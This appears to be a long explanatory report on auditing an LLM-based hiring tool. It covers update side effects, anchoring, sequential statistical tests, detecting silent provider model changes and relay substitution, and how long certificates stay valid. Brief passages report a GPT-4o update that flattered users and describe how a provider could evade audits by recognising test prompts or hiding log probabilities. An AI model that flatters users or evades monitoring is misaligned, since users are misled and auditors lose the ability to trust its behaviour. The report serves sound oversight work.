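Usama and Qadir tested updates on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas, taking a model's most probable answer as its decision. The main updates taught a model medicine, law, or a company rule to file science and technology news under business. Usama and Qadir trained these updates as small add-ons with LoRA, as many companies do. Only about 7 to 36 percent of the decisions these updates changed were inside the declared scope. The table gives one training run for each update, and its last column shows the results with anchoring, which penalises the new model for departing from the old one's decisions.

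| Update and model | Changes inside the scope | Out-of-scope change rate | Rate with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Medical, Llama | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal, Qwen | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Legal, Llama | 22.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News rule, Qwen | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| News rule, Llama | 7.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

After the medical and legal updates, overall accuracy outside the scope changed by at most 1.3 points, but 7 to 13 percent of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A test of average accuracy would have missed most of the damage and passed these updates.

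The news rule did lower accuracy outside its scope, by 7 to 11 points. The training examples always listed "Science/Technology" as option D and "Business" as option C, so the models partly learned to prefer the letter C. More than 80 percent of their out-of-scope changes were to C. Shuffling the options during training cut Qwen's out-of-scope change rate from 21.8 to 7.9 percent. The hiring vendor could make a similar mistake if most of its new examples with gaps came from one shop and had the same outcome.

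A description of an update was almost useless for predicting which other decisions the update would change. The old model's uncertainty was a better predictor. The medical and legal updates changed 50 to 60 percent of out-of-scope decisions that had been nearly tied, but under 1 percent of the most confident ones. In hiring, applicants just above or below the cut-off are therefore probably the most at risk from a side effect.

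### Anchoring an update to the old model

To anchor an update, the developer adds a second term to what the training algorithm tries to minimise:

training loss = error on the new task + β × departure from the old model

The departure is a KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. The developer computes it on ordinary inputs, and β sets its weight. The inputs don't need to be labelled with the right answers, because the old model's answers serve as the reference.

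Across 256 trained models, this divergence on out-of-scope inputs correlated closely with the out-of-scope change rate (rank correlation 0.94). That helps explain why more familiar remedies did less well. Training more gently or scaling down the finished update limits the size of the change but doesn't control where it occurs. A strong penalty on the training questions themselves kept other decisions stable but nearly wiped out the news rule that the update was meant to teach.

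No ordinary LoRA update passed a test with a 5 percent limit on out-of-scope changes. With anchoring, the medical, legal and news updates all passed on both main models after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled out-of-scope questions, although some needed a larger β than the one in the table. After retraining with new random seeds, they passed again on questions that Usama and Qadir had set aside. Anchoring also worked on a Qwen model with 72 billion weights but mostly failed on a Mistral model. It reduced Qwen's small medical gain from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

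The inputs used for anchoring need the same format as the real task. General chat text barely helped, while multiple-choice questions from other sources worked nearly as well as questions from the original collection. The hiring vendor should therefore anchor on old applications formatted with the tool's own prompt, and the auditor should test on different applications.

A vendor that fine-tunes through a provider's service may not be able to change the training loss, but it could upload old applications labelled with the old tool's decisions. A similar method reduced Qwen's out-of-scope change rate to 6.5 percent for the medical update and 6.6 percent for the news rule. Both rates are lower than with ordinary training but still over the limit.

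### The noise floor

Some of a model's decisions change even when nobody has updated it. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly alter how the chips round numbers, which is enough to change a close decision. Usama and Qadir reran unchanged models with different batches, and 0.4 to 1.2 percent of multiple-choice decisions changed. If the limit on changed decisions is set below this rate, no update can reliably pass.

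The floor is higher for longer answers, because one different word can change everything after it. Rerunning the two main models changed 4.0 to 6.8 percent of final answers to maths problems. On 2,000 open-ended chat requests, it changed the substance of 21.4 percent of Qwen's responses and 11.4 percent of Llama's, as judged by another model. No update passed even a 10 percent limit on chat. The method suits a hiring tool that returns a score and applies a cut-off, but not one that writes recruiters a page about each candidate.

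The hiring tool's random word choice probably makes its results vary more between identical runs than those in the multiple-choice tests. If 3 percent of decisions change when the auditor runs the old version twice, the vendor should make the tool more consistent before testing an update, for example by averaging several scores for each applicant. The vendor would then have to use the same averaging for real decisions.

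### Testing 300 applications

Each month the retailer receives about 900 applications without a gap, so the auditor can draw 300 at random within two weeks. The vendor must not have used any of them for training or for choosing between versions. The auditor wants 95 percent confidence that the rate of out-of-scope changes is below 5 percent.

If the true rate were exactly 5 percent, the expected number of changed decisions among the 300 would be 15. The chance of 8 or fewer would be 3.4 percent, and the chance of 9 or fewer would be 6.5 percent. The update therefore passes with 8 changes and fails with 9, even though 9 is only 3 percent of the sample. This margin protects applicants from updates that would pass by luck, but it also causes some acceptable updates to fail. An update with a true rate of 2 percent passes about 85 percent of the time. An update with a true rate of 3 percent fails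 more often than not, as would an unchanged tool with a noise floor of 3 percent.

If the vendor submits four candidate versions and wants to use whichever passes, the auditor has to divide the 5 percent error allowance among them. Each version then gets 1.25 percent, and the maximum number of changes it may make falls from 8 to 6.

An update can pass the test for applicants as a whole and still change many decisions for one group. In one of Usama and Qadir's experiments, an anchored update changed only 5.3 percent of Qwen's out-of-scope decisions overall but about 90 percent of those on one closely related set of questions. The auditor should therefore choose important groups in advance and test them separately. Even if no decisions change, the auditor needs at least 59 cases from a group to show that it meets a 5 percent limit with 95 percent confidence. A random sample of 300 may not include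 that many applicants over sixty, so the auditor may have to collect more cases from that group.

### Why repeated looks mislead

If 9 decisions change, the vendor will probably ask the auditor to test another hundred applications. That seems reasonable, but each extra look gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. With ten independent looks, each with a 5 percent chance of a false result, the chance of at least one is

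1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Each check of a growing sample reuses the earlier cases, so the error usually builds up more slowly than this, but it can still become large. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose true rate was exactly at a 2 percent limit and recalculated a standard confidence bound after every five cases. Within 20,000 cases, 33 percent of these updates passed at least once. When they calculated the bound only once, at the end, 4.4 percent passed.

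An anytime-valid test keeps the error below 5 percent however often the auditor looks. A simple version works like a bet that the update changes fewer than 5 percent of out-of-scope decisions. The auditor starts with 1 point and follows rules fixed in advance:

- For each unchanged decision, multiply the points by 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03.
- For each changed decision, multiply them by 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or 0.4.
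- Approve the update if the points reach 20.

The 0.02 is the auditor's guess at the rate for a good update. A poor guess makes the test slower but not less safe. If the true rate is 5 percent, the bet is exactly fair:

0.95 × (0.98 ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1

In a fair game, the chance of turning 1 point into 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the game lasts. If the true rate is higher, the chance is even lower, so the auditor can check the points after every application and stop as soon as they reach 20.

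With no changes, the update passes after 97 applications. Each change adds about 30, and an audit with 8 changes passes by application 341, compared with 300 for the fixed test. The 41 extra applications are worthwhile because the audit can continue when the result is close. Usama and Qadir's version combines several such bets, and it wrongly approved 3.3 percent of the simulated updates at the limit.

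### Regression tests and DISCERN

This test does not show whether the changed decisions are right or whether applicants are better off, so the retailer needs other tests for that. An update that corrected 18 unfair rejections outside the envelope would get the same result as one that introduced 18. Usama and Qadir deliberately count beneficial changes against an update because the test concerns where the update changed decisions.

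A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases with known answers after each change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact set that covers core tasks and past failures, rerun whenever the model, the prompt or the retrieval system changes. The test takes few resources to run. It should include the cases of the older applicants who were treated badly because of an earlier model swap. It cannot detect a new problem in a kind of application that the set doesn't include.

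*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes DISCERN, a test of whether the new version makes more errors than the old one. It saves work by ignoring every case on which the two versions agree, since they are then either both right or both wrong. In the example with 48 changed decisions, the error rate can't have risen by more than 4.8 percentage points in that month's applications, even if recruiters judged every changed decision to be wrong. If an increase of that size is acceptable, and the sample is large enough to show that the true rate of disagreement is also acceptable, recruiters don't have to judge any cases.

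If the two versions disagree too often for the update to pass without human judgements, the recruiters judge a random sample of the changed decisions. In experiments with harmless updates and a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 56 percent passed without any judgements. Where the versions disagreed on more than 1 percent of cases, a typical audit needed 327 judgements, compared with 2,906 when Balachandran sampled from all cases. DISCERN also uses an anytime-valid test. Only its stage without human judgements is limited to updates with little total disagreement, although Usama and Qadir describe the whole method that way.

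An update can reduce errors overall but increase them for people outside its scope. Suppose recruiters review all 48 changed decisions and prefer the new decision in 28 of the 30 cases with a gap, but in only 5 of the 18 without one. The new version is right in 33 cases and the old one in 15, so the update makes 18 fewer errors per 1,000 applicants, but 8 more among those without a gap. DISCERN can test groups separately and might detect this increase with enough applications. The envelope test could easily pass the update, because it changes decisions for only 18 of the 900 people without a gap, or 2 percent.

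| Method | What it tests | Human judgements needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Whether known cases still come out right | One for each case, prepared in advance | Problems in cases outside the set |
| DISCERN | Whether errors have increased by more than a tolerance | None, or a sample of changed decisions | Harm to a group that nobody tested separately |
| Declared envelope | Whether decisions changed outside the scope | None | Whether any change was right |

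The auditor can combine all three methods for the hiring tool, starting with the regression test because it takes minutes and a clear failure makes the other two unnecessary. The envelope test comes next. Recruiters then judge the changed decisions, and the auditor counts those inside and outside the envelope separately.

### Approve, limit or reject

The retailer should approve the update if it passes the regression and envelope tests and recruiters mostly prefer the new decisions, both for applicants with gaps and for everyone else. It should reject an update that does not help applicants with gaps, even if no other decision changes.

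If the update helps applicants with a gap but fails the envelope test, the retailer can limit its use to those applicants. The vendor's software sends applications with a gap to the new version and all others to the old one, so the update cannot change any out-of-scope decision. Usama and Qadir considered having an AI model decide which inputs were in scope, but the model recognised only 63 to 77 percent of them. The retailer's rule depends on dates, so software applying it should do much better. The drawback is that two models now score people competing for the same jobs, and a score of 72 from one may not mean the same as a 72 from the other. The auditor should check how many qualified applicants each version rejects at the cut-off.

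Small side effects can add up over several updates. Usama and Qadir applied four updates in a row to each main model and counted the decisions that had changed outside all four scopes. With ordinary training, the figures were 19.0 percent for Qwen and 41.1 percent for Llama. With anchoring, they were 4.3 and 5.8 percent. For the anchored models, adding up the limits from the four separate tests gave upper limits of 12.0 and 17.6 percent, while comparing the final model directly with the original lowered them to 5.2 and 6.8 percent. The auditor can make that direct comparison only if the vendor keeps the January version running until the next full audit.

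## Detecting changes the provider did not announce

The tests for a declared update are useful only when someone knows an update is coming, but a provider can change the model, its filters or its servers without telling the vendor. The vendor or the retailer's auditor can still compare new replies with old ones using only API access. The comparison often reveals that something changed, but finding out whether the change affects applicants takes more work.

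### A changed habit or a lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number is prime. In the first version of the test, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

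In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at identifying primes. They tested the same March and June versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither usually checked for divisors, so fine-tuning had probably changed the model's usual guess without removing an ability.

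Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the combined set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The 84 percent may not reflect real skill. About two thirds of composite numbers in the range they used end in an even digit or a 5, and a model that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, so this shortcut would have failed on their test.

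A change in how a model responds can still break a product. The June version of GPT-4 often added text around its computer code, so software built to run the whole reply as code no longer worked. It also tended to skip the step-by-step reasoning requested in the prompt, and the average length of its answers to the prime number questions fell from 638 characters to 4.

The auditor's 400 test applications all come from qualified people, so they have the same weakness as the 500 primes. If the model started passing everyone, the measured error rate would fall from 10 percent to zero, which would look like an improvement. A test set for monitoring therefore needs unqualified applicants too.

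Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots with different names, so anyone could have known that the models differed. Detecting a change in a model whose name stays the same requires repeating the same test over time.

### Replaying the same applications

The simplest method is to save a fixed set of applications, run them through the tool every week, and compare the decisions one by one. *RADE* (2026) recommends inspecting the cases whose outcome changed and testing new cases alongside the fixed set.

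The auditor first has to run the unchanged tool twice on the same applications to measure how often its decisions change by chance. Suppose the vendor has made the tool consistent enough that only 1 percent do. Among 400 applications, the auditor then expects 4 changes. An alarm set at 9 or more changes would go off by chance in about 2 percent of runs, or roughly once a year with weekly runs. If the provider changes the model in a way that alters 5 percent of decisions, the auditor expects 20 changes, and the alarm will almost certainly go off.

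The main drawback is cost. If each application takes 1,000 tokens at $3 per million, a run of 400 applications costs $1.20. Weekly runs would cost about $62 a year, and hourly runs about $10,500. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, a public project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

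### Testing whether two sets of replies come from the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from a reference and from the API. The reference can be the published weights of an open model or the same API at an earlier date. The test compares pairs of replies, position by position, and calculates how often they match:

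distance = match within old + match within new − 2 × match between old and new

Suppose two old replies to a prompt match at 40 percent of positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new reply match at only 28 percent. The distance, a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.24. It would be close to zero if nothing had changed. The auditor shuffles the old and new replies together many times and recalculates the distance each time to find out how large it can be by chance.

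With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4 percent of the time. The alterations included rounding the model's weights to 8 or 4 bits and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test was much less likely to detect weights rounded only to 16 bits.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 gave different replies from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed them all. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. Each audit cost less than $1.

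A failed test does not mean a service is worse. The distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their scores on programming problems. The retailer would still have to replay its applications to learn whether any decisions had changed.

### Watching a single token

Chauvin and colleagues detect changes far more cheaply, using the probabilities that some APIs return with each token. Their monitor sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. It repeats this several times and averages the results, because the values vary slightly between identical requests. It then tests whether the averages have changed by more than this variation. Changing a model usually alters all its weights, so even a meaningless prompt can reveal the change.

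In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect with every method tried. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had no independent record of what had happened. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

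Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* therefore presents a method that needs only the model's text output. The method looks for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable. With randomness set to its minimum, an unchanged model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. After even a small change, the model usually gives only one of them.

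Three replies from an exactly tied prompt all agree by chance 1 time in 4. The chance that this happens on five such prompts at once is

(1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.001

so 15 very short requests can provide strong evidence of a change. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt on 78 percent of 131 endpoints. They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. They could confirm one of these from a public record. On 29 January 2026, Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

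### Comparing the methods

The table shows how well each method distinguished original models from slightly altered ones. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The figures for tied prompts come from the later paper, which used a partly different set of models, so small differences in AUC mean little.

| Method | Access needed | AUC | Cost per year | How a provider could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
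| Replaying 100 exam questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 | Recognise the questions |
| Model equality testing | Text, with several replies per prompt | 0.67 | $146 | Alter only some of the replies |
| Log probabilities | Probabilities for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 | Stop returning them, or store old values |
| Tied prompts | The first token, with minimum randomness | 0.90 | $2.20 | Recognise the prompts, or hide the first token |

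Cai and colleagues' audits of model substitution are a useful check on these results because they assume the provider wants to avoid detection. Such a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model, or it could send only some customers' requests to a cheaper one. When 20 percent of replies came from an 8-bit version of the model, model equality testing did no better than chance. For smaller models, the test detected the 8-bit version less than 20 percent of the time even when that version produced every reply.

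Simpler checks did worse. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were right about 50 percent of the time when distinguishing an original from its rounded version, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself does not help much either, because a system prompt can make it claim to be another model. Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest software method and attestation the more robust remedy.

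Deliberate evasion is probably a smaller risk for the retailer than an ordinary change that nobody mentions. Replayed applications are also hard to recognise if the vendor sends them in the tool's usual format, mixed with new ones. Using both kinds of test is best. A one-token check is small enough to run every hour, and it can trigger a replay of the 400 applications when it detects a change. The weekly replay should continue because the one-token check can miss changes that affect only long prompts. The vendor has to run the one-token check or let the auditor query the model directly.

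### Why an old reference can mislead

An auditor who compares a model's current replies with stored ones may blame the wrong company for a difference. This can happen when a vendor buys access to the model through a relay, a company that passes requests on to the provider. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) checks relays against stored fingerprints of the models they claim to offer. If the provider has changed the model since the auditor stored the fingerprint, an honest relay could fail the check.

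Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, avoid stored references when they audit reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. More effort produces more tokens and usually costs more, so a relay may profit from quietly changing it. Their method, SWAP, works as follows:

1. The auditor creates a new puzzle with a known answer and sends it to the relay twice, once at the effort the customer pays for and once at a lower effort. A coin toss decides which goes first.
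2. A program scores both answers and records which is better. Ties do not count.
3. If the relay treats both requests alike, each is equally likely to win. Seven wins in a row for the higher effort would then have a probability of (1/2)⁷, or 0.8 percent.
4. The auditor certifies the service when the higher effort has won often enough, using an anytime-valid test.

SWAP worked on 20 of 27 models. It certified every honest service and wrongly certified 3.7 percent of those that had secretly lowered the effort. For most of the other seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, low effort did about as well as high effort on the puzzles. Six of the seven commercial relays audited failed on at least one model. Of the 20 failures, 9 looked like reduced effort and 11 like increased effort, which would overcharge customers who pay by the token.

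The researchers also repeated the test on four dates through a channel known to be honest. For Gemini 3 Flash, high effort beat low effort by 26 percentage points on 24 October but by only 7 points on 26 November. An auditor who used the October result as a reference in November could have accused an honest relay of cheating. Each result came from only 28 to 50 pairs of requests, so some of the change may be chance, but a stored reference based on so few pairs would be just as misleading.

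This is a reason to compare versions of the hiring tool on the same day wherever possible. If the vendor keeps the January snapshot available, the auditor can send the same applications to it and to the current version within the same hour. If the model is open, the auditor can run a separate copy as the reference. If the model is closed and only the current version is available, the stored January decisions are the only reference. The auditor should then keep several runs from different days to see how much the results usually vary.

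### How many applicants it takes to see a change

The retailer could also monitor the share of real applicants who pass. This costs almost nothing, but needs many more cases than a replay because each period has different people in it. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of applications needed in each period is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

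where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new pass rates. The retailer receives 1,000 applications a month.

| Fall in the pass rate | Applications per period | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 20 percent | 290 | 9 days |
| 30 to 25 percent | 1,250 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 30 to 28 percent | 8,100 | 8 months |
| 30 to 29 percent | 32,600 | 2 years and 9 months |

A longer baseline reduces the number of new applications needed to detect a change. If the same version of the tool has already scored 12,000 applications, about 620 new ones are enough to detect a fall from 30 to 25 percent. But for a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, collecting 1,250 cases takes more than a year.

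Replaying a fixed set is much more sensitive because the applicants stay the same. A fall from 30 to 25 percent means at least 5 percent of decisions have changed, which the weekly replay of 400 applications would almost certainly detect.

Waiting for a period to end delays detection if the change happened at its start. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends online change-point detection, which checks results as they arrive and balances false alarms against delay. A classic version keeps a running total. The retailer normally passes about 75 of 250 applicants a week and would pass an average of 62.5 if the rate fell to 25 percent. Each week, the method subtracts the actual number of passes from the midpoint of these two figures, 68.75, and adds the result to the total. If the total is negative, the method resets it to zero.

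With the alarm set at 14, the retailer would detect the fall after about three weeks on average and have a false alarm roughly every two and a half years. Setting it at 22 would increase the average detection time to about four weeks but reduce false alarms to roughly one every 18 years.

### A changed model or changed applicants

The pass rate can also fall because different people are applying. Suppose half of January's applicants have shop experience, and the tool passes 40 percent of them and 20 percent of the others. The overall rate is 30 percent. In June, only a quarter have experience:

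0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25 percent

The tool has not changed how it treats either group. To check this, the auditor applies June's pass rate for each group to January's mix of applicants. The result is 30 percent again, so the change in the mix explains the whole fall. If June's rates had been 35 and 15 percent, the result would be 25 percent, which would suggest that the tool had changed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used a similar adjustment in a study of GPT-4.1, which asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the four weeks went on. The decline remained when the researchers held the mix of users at its first-week values.

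This adjustment works only for differences that the retailer has recorded. If June's applicants have weaker references and nobody has recorded that, the tool will wrongly appear to have become stricter. The replayed applications are better evidence because they are the same in June as in January. If the tool's decisions on them hold steady while the live pass rate falls, the applicants have probably changed. If those decisions have changed by more than the noise floor, something in the tool has changed, even if the applicants have too.

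Common monitoring software tests whether inputs or scores have shifted. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) names the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the Population Stability Index, which compares the share of the data in each category. These tests can show that more of the applicants are inexperienced. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) points out that inputs can shift without making a model worse, and that a model can become wrong while its inputs stay stable. The retailer learns only months later whether the people it hired do well.

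### What monitoring caught and missed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's evaluations before release had missed the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because trials with users had gone well. Users' complaints after the release made the problem obvious.

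Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem when combined. A vendor that approves each change separately could make the same mistake. A similar update to the hiring model might raise the scores of applicants who praise themselves. The weekly replay would detect this only if it included such applications.

Anthropic's three faults in August and September 2025 were harder to notice because they affected only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that, from 5 August, one fault sent 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased this share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. InfoQ (2025) describes the other two faults. One corrupted some output from three models, and the other, a compiler bug,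 affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Users complained for weeks, but each fault had different symptoms, and many people saw no problem. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the faults, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. On 12 September, Anthropic reported on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes, and on 17 September it declared the incident over.

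The weekly replay would probably have missed the start of this misrouting. At 0.8 percent, about 3 of the 400 applications would have gone to the wrong servers, which is below the noise floor. In the worst hour, 64 would have. If a quarter of those had produced a different decision, the 16 changes would have set off the alarm, but only if the replay ran in that hour. Spreading the replay over the week, at about 57 applications a day, gives a better chance of catching a temporary fault. Some faults are too rare even for that. On Amazon's service, misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent, and an auditor would need about 1,700 requests for a 95 percent chance of encountering it at least once.

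Similar changes have continued in 2026. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. The API name was an alias, so using a fixed snapshot would have avoided this kind of change, though not Anthropic's faults, which came from the servers.

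### What to do on an alarm

An alarm from the one-token check is a reason to replay the applications, and does not justify switching off the tool. If the replay also shows more changed decisions than the noise floor allows, the retailer should assume that the January audit no longer describes the tool. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict procedure for a change of model, in which the operator suspends the system at once, discards the old baseline, validates the new version, and only then restores the service. The retailer can adapt this:

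1. **Stop automatic rejections.** Recruiters review everyone the tool would reject, about 160 people a week. The tool can still suggest scores if the recruiters do not see them until they have decided.

2. **Save the evidence and repeat the test.** The auditor keeps the raw replies with their times, model names and system fingerprints, then replays the applications on another day. If the change has disappeared, it may have been a temporary fault, which still needs an explanation.

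3. **Check the measuring equipment.** The auditor confirms that the test prompts, settings and scoring code are the same as before. If another AI model judges the replies, that model may have changed instead. *MOSS* (2026) recommends recording the judge's identity with every run for this reason.

4. **Find the source.** The auditor compares the tool's current details with its identity record, starting with the vendor's prompt, filters and cut-off. The vendor checks the provider's status page and change log, then asks the provider directly. A refusal to answer goes in the audit file.

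5. **Go back or test again.** If an earlier snapshot is still available and passes the replay, the vendor can return to it. Otherwise, the auditor tests the new version as if the vendor had proposed it as an update. The retailer resumes automatic rejections only if it passes.

6. **Set a new baseline, but keep the old one.** Future replays should use the approved version as their reference, but the auditor still needs the January results to catch small changes that add up.

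7. **Review past decisions.** The change could have happened at any time since the last clean replay. The retailer has recruiters look again at everyone the tool rejected since then, and contacts those it should have passed while the jobs are still open.

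## Deciding what a certificate may say and when it expires

A certificate would let other people rely on the January tests of the hiring tool without repeating them. The auditor has to decide what the certificate covers and how long it lasts. The duration is harder to decide, because it depends partly on the provider, which can change or retire the model at any time.

### How long an audit result stays accurate

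In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated the same fairness audit over thirteen months to see whether its results would last. Each model received a short pitch for a language-learning start-up with a founder profile, then replied with whether to invest and an amount in euros. The founder had one of 36 names, which signalled gender and one of six origins, and had studied either at an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or at a less famous one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

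Those combinations make 216 founders. Facchini submitted each one 25 times, so a run took 5,400 calls. The first runs took place on 14 September 2025, the next exactly a year later, and the last five weeks after that. Including some extra pitches in the last round, the study used 248,400 calls in total.

Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs of the original pitch, with a premium of 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. In the last round, six models also judged five other kinds of start-up, such as logistics software and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The premium was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini argues only that the premium is large and common enough to track over time, not that it is unfair.

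The premium persisted, but three of the four models audited in 2025 were no longer available for a repeat audit. Together AI withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its standard service in May 2026, Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411 at the end of that month, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June. A one-year certificate issued for any of these three in September 2025 would have had more than three months left when the model was withdrawn.

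Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated snapshot, was still available under the same name. Facchini sent it the same prompts as before. The elite premium had fallen from 16,950 to 12,966 euros, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A premium for French names over White American ones had disappeared.

Both changes are statistically significant if every call is treated as independent. But the 5,400 calls used only 36 names, so the 150 calls for each name are not independent. Facchini also tested nine effects, which raises the chance of a false alarm. After a strict correction for both problems, no single effect had changed significantly. A joint test of all nine still gave p = 0.005, so an overall shift at least this large would occur about once in 200 times if nothing had changed. An auditor could conclude that the 2025 report no longer fitted the model, but could not tell which of its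 findings were out of date.

Even the joint result is weaker evidence of a change at OpenAI than it looks, because the test allows for chance differences between names but not between days. When Facchini repeated the audit after five weeks with the same code and settings, gpt-4.1's results had barely changed. But the premium for Claude Fable 5.1 had risen from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, and the increase remained statistically significant after the correction. Each model had only one such repeat, so nobody can tell whether Anthropic changed something or the model varies that much anyway. Either way, a result from one day may not hold a month later. The retailer's auditor ran all 400 applications in under three hours on 12 January, so they should repeat the test on another day before certifying anything.

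The study has other limits. It covers one task and only one model that kept the same name all year, and the 2025 replies do not show which model answered. Facchini settled on the main hypotheses after collecting the data from the first two rounds.

### What happens when a successor takes over

Customers of a retired model usually move to its successor, so Facchini compared four retired models with their successors. The pattern of effects differed in every pair. But only OpenAI's two models ran on the same day, so the differences in the other three pairs could come from the change of model or from the year between runs.

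The older DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave funded elite founders about 30,400 euros more than other funded founders. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about 9,400 euros more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported that the premium had shrunk by more than two thirds. An auditor of a hiring model would make the same mistake by comparing the average scores of people who pass without checking who passes.

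The two Mistral models show why a certificate must state which measure it uses. From the old model to the new one, the gap in euros fell from 24,084 to 19,691, which could be chance. In standard deviations, the gap more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51, because the new model's amounts varied much less.

Facchini recommends auditing classes of models instead of single models, arguing that a whole class shares the bias while audit evidence covers only one model on one date. That would help an auditor decide what to look for. If the vendor moves to a new model, the auditor should expect a preference for famous universities and test for it. But the premium varied fivefold between runs, so an audit of the class cannot establish the premium for a particular tool.

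### How much notice providers give

Facchini also analysed 43 passages from the public documents of five providers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. One person classified the passages with help from a language model, so the study does not measure how closely two readers would agree.

| Company | Stated notice for ordinary models | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1 |
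| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | The audited model is still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. These promises also appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the standard contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. Mistral comes closest by promising reasonable notice before discontinuation, but its terms don't specify a number of days. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

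Whether a notice period is long enough depends on how long a new audit takes. For the hiring tool, a reasonable estimate is eight weeks: four to collect about 900 applications that the new model cannot have seen, two for recruiters to judge them, and two for the tests and the report. Anthropic's 60 days would leave four days to spare, but Together AI's two to three weeks would end before the recruiters started judging.

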